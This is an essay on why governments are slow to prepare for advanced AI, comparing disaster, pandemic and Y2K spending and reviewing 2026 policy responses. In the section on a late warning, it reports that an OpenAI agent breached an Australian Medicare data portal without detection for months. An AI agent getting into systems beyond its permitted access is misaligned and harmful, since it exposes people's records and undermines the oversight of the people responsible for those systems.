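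Congress did provide emergency money for swine flu, Ebola and Zika in those years. But a health department can't easily hire an epidemiologist for a permanent job with money that runs out in 18 months. When Covid-19 arrived, the regular programme was near its smallest size.

AI preparation could easily follow the same pattern, since much of it also depends on skilled people who need steady jobs. If it does, the surge in money and attention in 2026 will be a poor guide to spending in 2030. But outbreaks end, whereas AI companies keep releasing more capable models.

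### The Year 2000 problem

Companies and governments did spend heavily on fixing the year 2000 computer bug before it had done much harm. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated pensions, interest and delivery dates. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that repairs would cost American businesses and public bodies about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, including a little over $8 billion for the federal government. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

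Everyone knew the deadline for fixing the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers could find the faults by searching the code, or by setting a computer's clock forward to see what broke. A company with a faulty payroll system would be unable to pay its own staff, and its customers might sue it. American regulators required listed companies to tell investors how their repairs were going.

Even with these advantages, most of the work came late. The computer scientist Robert Bemer had warned about two-digit years in 1971, but heavy spending began only about five years before the deadline.

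Some of the money spent on preparing for Y2K was probably wasted. Italy spent far less and also had few serious failures, though the comparison isn't fair because countries that started late often relied less on old computer systems and could use repairs that software makers had already developed for others. Nobody has worked out how much of the $100 billion was necessary. A politician who remembers Y2K as a false alarm may be harder to persuade to prepare for AI.

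| Hazard | When it will strike | What past cases can tell us | Who has to act | Who gains from its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms and floods | Unknown, but often in a known season and place | A great deal, from thousands of records | Governments and property owners | Almost nobody |
| Pandemics | Unknown | Something, though very large ones are rare | Mostly governments | Almost nobody |
| Year 2000 problem | On a fixed date | Little, but owners could test their systems | Owners of the software | Almost nobody by the late 1990s |
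| Rapid AI progress | Unknown and disputed | Very little, since nothing like it has happened | Developers, governments and many possible victims | Developers, investors and users |

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on a dollar spent on preparedness because the country had already suffered decades of storms. AI lacks such past cases, so any similar estimate has to start with somebody's judgement about the risk.

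The last column shows perhaps the biggest difference. A rule that delays an AI model loses its developer money and makes its customers wait for a better product, and both can lobby against it, whereas preventing a flood doesn't take away anyone's profits. We therefore expect governments to be slower to restrict AI than to prepare for storms. The difference matters much less for disease detection, hospital backups or unemployment systems, because these don't restrict AI. For them, the evidence on disaster spending is a fairly good guide.

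### Amodei's explanation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why governments had done so little. He argued that people who looked only at what AI could already do thought it resembled a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and most policymakers were hard to convince that they needed more than a hands-off approach. Even willing governments would have struggled to write good rules, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Anthropic therefore asked for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

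Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities became public in April 2026, settled the argument about whether AI could be dangerous. He now wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. He welcomes policymakers' growing interest but worries that their first measures are "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress".

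This account suits Anthropic because it presents the company as having been right early, attributes the delay mainly to other people's lack of foresight, and uses one of Anthropic's own products as proof. It also includes little about the industry's resistance to rules. Many legislators were evidently willing to act before any of these effects were visible. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union also adopted its AI Act that year.

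But part of Newsom's reasoning supports Amodei's argument. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how risky their uses were. That is the kind of design problem Amodei describes, and it would have been hard to solve in 2024.

Amodei's advice could also cause the same delay again. He expects serious dangers from AI systems acting on their own to follow fairly soon, and thinks they may require much stricter rules, but he doesn't want governments to act too early. Yet he writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time. If both are true, a government that waits for each danger to become definite will be late for most of them. He proposes laying foundations now so that governments can react faster next time, but that work will help only if somebody funds it.

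### The UN panel's findings

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) similarly finds that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The report comes from forty scientists and experts from around the world who were not promoting a company.

Several of its findings help to explain why governments are slow:

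- Developers design most safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules.
- 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from binding laws to codes of ethics, but they are fragmented and people rarely measure whether they work.

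The last finding makes the number of new laws a less reliable measure of preparedness, because a government could adopt ten more and be no better prepared. The panel admits that evidence on what works is limited, so it can't tell governments which measures to copy.

The panel also describes the evidence dilemma, in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same argument, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report on this point. The panel's members don't all endorse every statement, and its mandate excludes military AI, which may involve some of the most urgent decisions.

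The panel's timetable illustrates the problem. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Between January 2025 and the publication of the panel's preliminary report, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% to 88%.

### What governments did after Mythos Preview

Amodei's explanation implies that governments will move faster once they can see what AI does. Anthropic published its technical report on Mythos Preview on 7 April, long enough ago for a first test of this prediction.

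Some software makers acted within weeks. In May, three engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described using Mythos Preview to harden Firefox against attack. This part of the AI problem looks a lot like the Year 2000 problem. The faults are in Mozilla's own software, Mozilla can find and fix them, and it has a rough deadline because other developers will soon have similar models.

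The US government took eight weeks to produce a policy. President Trump backed away from an expected order in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), then signed one on 2 June. The order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough to need special attention, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) lists other parts of the order, including a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and wider access to defensive AI tools for state and local authorities. Agencies also had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government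 before releasing a model.

The framework is voluntary for developers. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that decides whether new drugs can be sold. In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing, and quotes a sceptic who asked what the government proposed to do with a model it received 30 days early.

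Meanwhile, federal agencies had trouble getting access to the new model for defending their own networks. On 10 June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos Preview. CISA, the national cyberdefence agency, got full access at about that time, roughly nine weeks after Anthropic's report. A week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House. A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon probably made adoption harder. In March, the Pentagon had moved to stop using Anthropic's products because of the safety limits the company wanted in its contracts, although the National Security Agency kept working with the company.

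The next table separates measures in operation from those that governments had announced, proposed or not yet started. The warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre comes from CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), and the Chinese draft from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

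| Government | Announced, proposed or not yet started | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The June order, and a voluntary accord with six AI companies in September | Voluntary testing of models before release, which began under President Biden; CISA's access to Mythos Preview from June |
| United Kingdom | A November warning of "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI agents | The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 |
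| European Union | A duty for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which dates from the 2024 AI Act but had not started by July | The AI Office, and rules for general-purpose models that began to apply in August 2025 |
| China | October draft of export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse | Registration of public chatbots with the authorities, required since 2023 |

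Most of what was operating predates Mythos Preview. The American testing centre had agreements with major developers before the June order, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected the new framework to build on the centre's work. This fits a common pattern in which a shock mainly gives existing organisations more work. It also makes the centre's small staff a more serious problem, because only Congress can give it new money, and an executive order can't.

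Governments also prepared mainly for the danger they had just seen. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems. Better cyber defences are valuable, but they do little about engineered pathogens, lost jobs or a small group seizing power.

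The warning seems to have had some effect. Within two months, an administration that disliked regulation set up a process for testing models, though outsiders can't judge how well the classified part works. New laws usually take longer. Congress passed its main bank reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. But on 14 October, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, were still urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). So far the warning seems to have sped up announcements much more than funded work.

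### A warning that arrived three months late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government began to plan tougher rules.

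This was close to an ideal warning because it did little damage, involved records people care about, and showed that an AI agent could get into a government system. Yet Australian officials could not act on it for about three months.

A legal duty to report such incidents is therefore one of the cheapest ways to prepare. Amodei's proposal includes prompt reporting, but it concerns American law, so the Australian government might not receive the reports. Governments addressed a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not admit to until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify each other quickly of accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

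Australia's response also suggests that whether a government acts depends heavily on who the victim is. The breach hit the government's own system, so officials had an obvious reason to respond. An agent that broke into a small company in another country might have caused more damage without prompting any new rules.

### Waiting for a crisis

Some researchers doubt that warnings as mild as this will ever be enough. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It attributes the deadlock to national interests that better summits won't change, rather than to a lack of foresight. The United States has little reason to constrain its own companies through a treaty, China won't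 let outsiders inspect confidential model weights, and other countries are afraid of losing access to the technology.

A crisis might prompt governments to act. It shortens the time for decisions, weakens the people who would normally block them, and makes cooperation look like a solution. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which hurt all the major economies at once and led to stricter capital rules for banks. Governments could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed, instead of creating new institutions.

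WannaCry, a computer attack in May 2017, is a less encouraging example. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack led governments to prepare better by strengthening their cyber agencies, but evidently not enough, since weak hospital defences are still high on most lists of things to fix before AI makes hacking easier.

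Countries sometimes cooperate before a disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases in Antarctica before anyone had fought over it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. But neither treaty required a powerful industry to give up much, so they are better precedents for agreements on space or autonomous weapons than for limits on AI companies. Wilkinson and colleagues also chose cases in which a crisis led to some reform. A fair test would include crises after which governments did very little.

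Depending on a crisis is risky because the first one may be too large to recover from. A crisis can also produce bad rules. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the American government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Officials later relied on it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised this. A law written just as quickly after an AI disaster might give a president control over the most capable models, with few limits on their use.

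Much of the remedy is to do the slow work before a crisis. The Option Space, a blog that compares past disasters, concludes that international action depends on five conditions being in place beforehand, and that without them even severe incidents may lead to poor responses. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties that they can sign quickly, give AI safety institutes the money and legal authority to respond to emergencies, and set up direct lines of communication with rival governments. They also want agreed triggers for emergency powers, with democratic checks on how those powers are used. These measures resemble capability-based planning, because a government can take most of them without knowing which crisis will come.

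Drafting treaties and emergency powers before a crisis has the same political weakness as building flood defences, since few voters will notice it. But it is cheap, because a few lawyers and technical experts could write emergency powers with narrow limits and an expiry date while nobody is frightened. The Patriot Act suggests that an expiry date alone would not be enough. Sixteen of its provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent.
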